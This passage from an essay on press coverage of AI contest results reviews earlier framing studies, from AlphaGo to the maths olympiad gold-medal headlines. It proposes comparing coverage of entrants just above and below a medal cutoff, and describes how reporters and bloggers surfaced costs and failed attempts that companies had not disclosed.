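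Studies of AI news have mostly looked at its subjects and tone. Researchers who compared coverage of AlphaGo's 2016 match with Lee Sedol found that the Chinese press was more likely than the American press to present the program as non-threatening. They attributed this to differences in culture and in how the two countries understood Go. Their comparison shows that the press in different countries can interpret the same five games differently, but they didn't measure whether reporters in either country overstated what five games could prove.

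*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) classified the topics, benefits and risks of AI that five newspapers covered from 2009 to 2018. According to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), most research on AI coverage maps the general discussion in this way.

Nobody seems to have measured how coverage changes when an AI system crosses a medal boundary. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) comes closest, with a simulation in which the media choose headlines from leaderboard changes, safety incidents, regulatory action and company announcements. It proposes varying the weight of each to see whether companies invest in whatever gets covered, but that experiment hasn't been run.

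Researchers could study real coverage by recording every entrant's score, counting the stories about each, and comparing the counts for systems just above and just below a medal cutoff. They would have to combine many contests, because one olympiad has too few AI entrants near the cutoff.

### What publicity adds

News coverage also reports facts that companies omit. Noam Brown of OpenAI told Reuters that the 2025 olympiad run had been "very expensive" but declined to give a figure. AFP told a wide audience that the organisers couldn't verify how much computing power was used or rule out human help. Gizmodo reported that publicly available models had scored at most 13 points on the same exam, which gave readers a better idea of what was new than the medal did.

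Bloggers and specialist sites ask such questions too. When OpenAI announced ten research results in August 2026 that had cost less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. OpenAI's much larger release in October did include the number of problems attempted.

The gold-medal headlines also reported real progress. People who took them seriously in July 2025 were better prepared for the following year than people who concluded from "Human teens beat AI" that machines couldn't do hard mathematics. But scrutiny can reach readers later than the first headline. RedNote's perfect score was news within two days of the olympiad's end, while DataNorth was still correcting a "widely repeated" account of it in mid-August.
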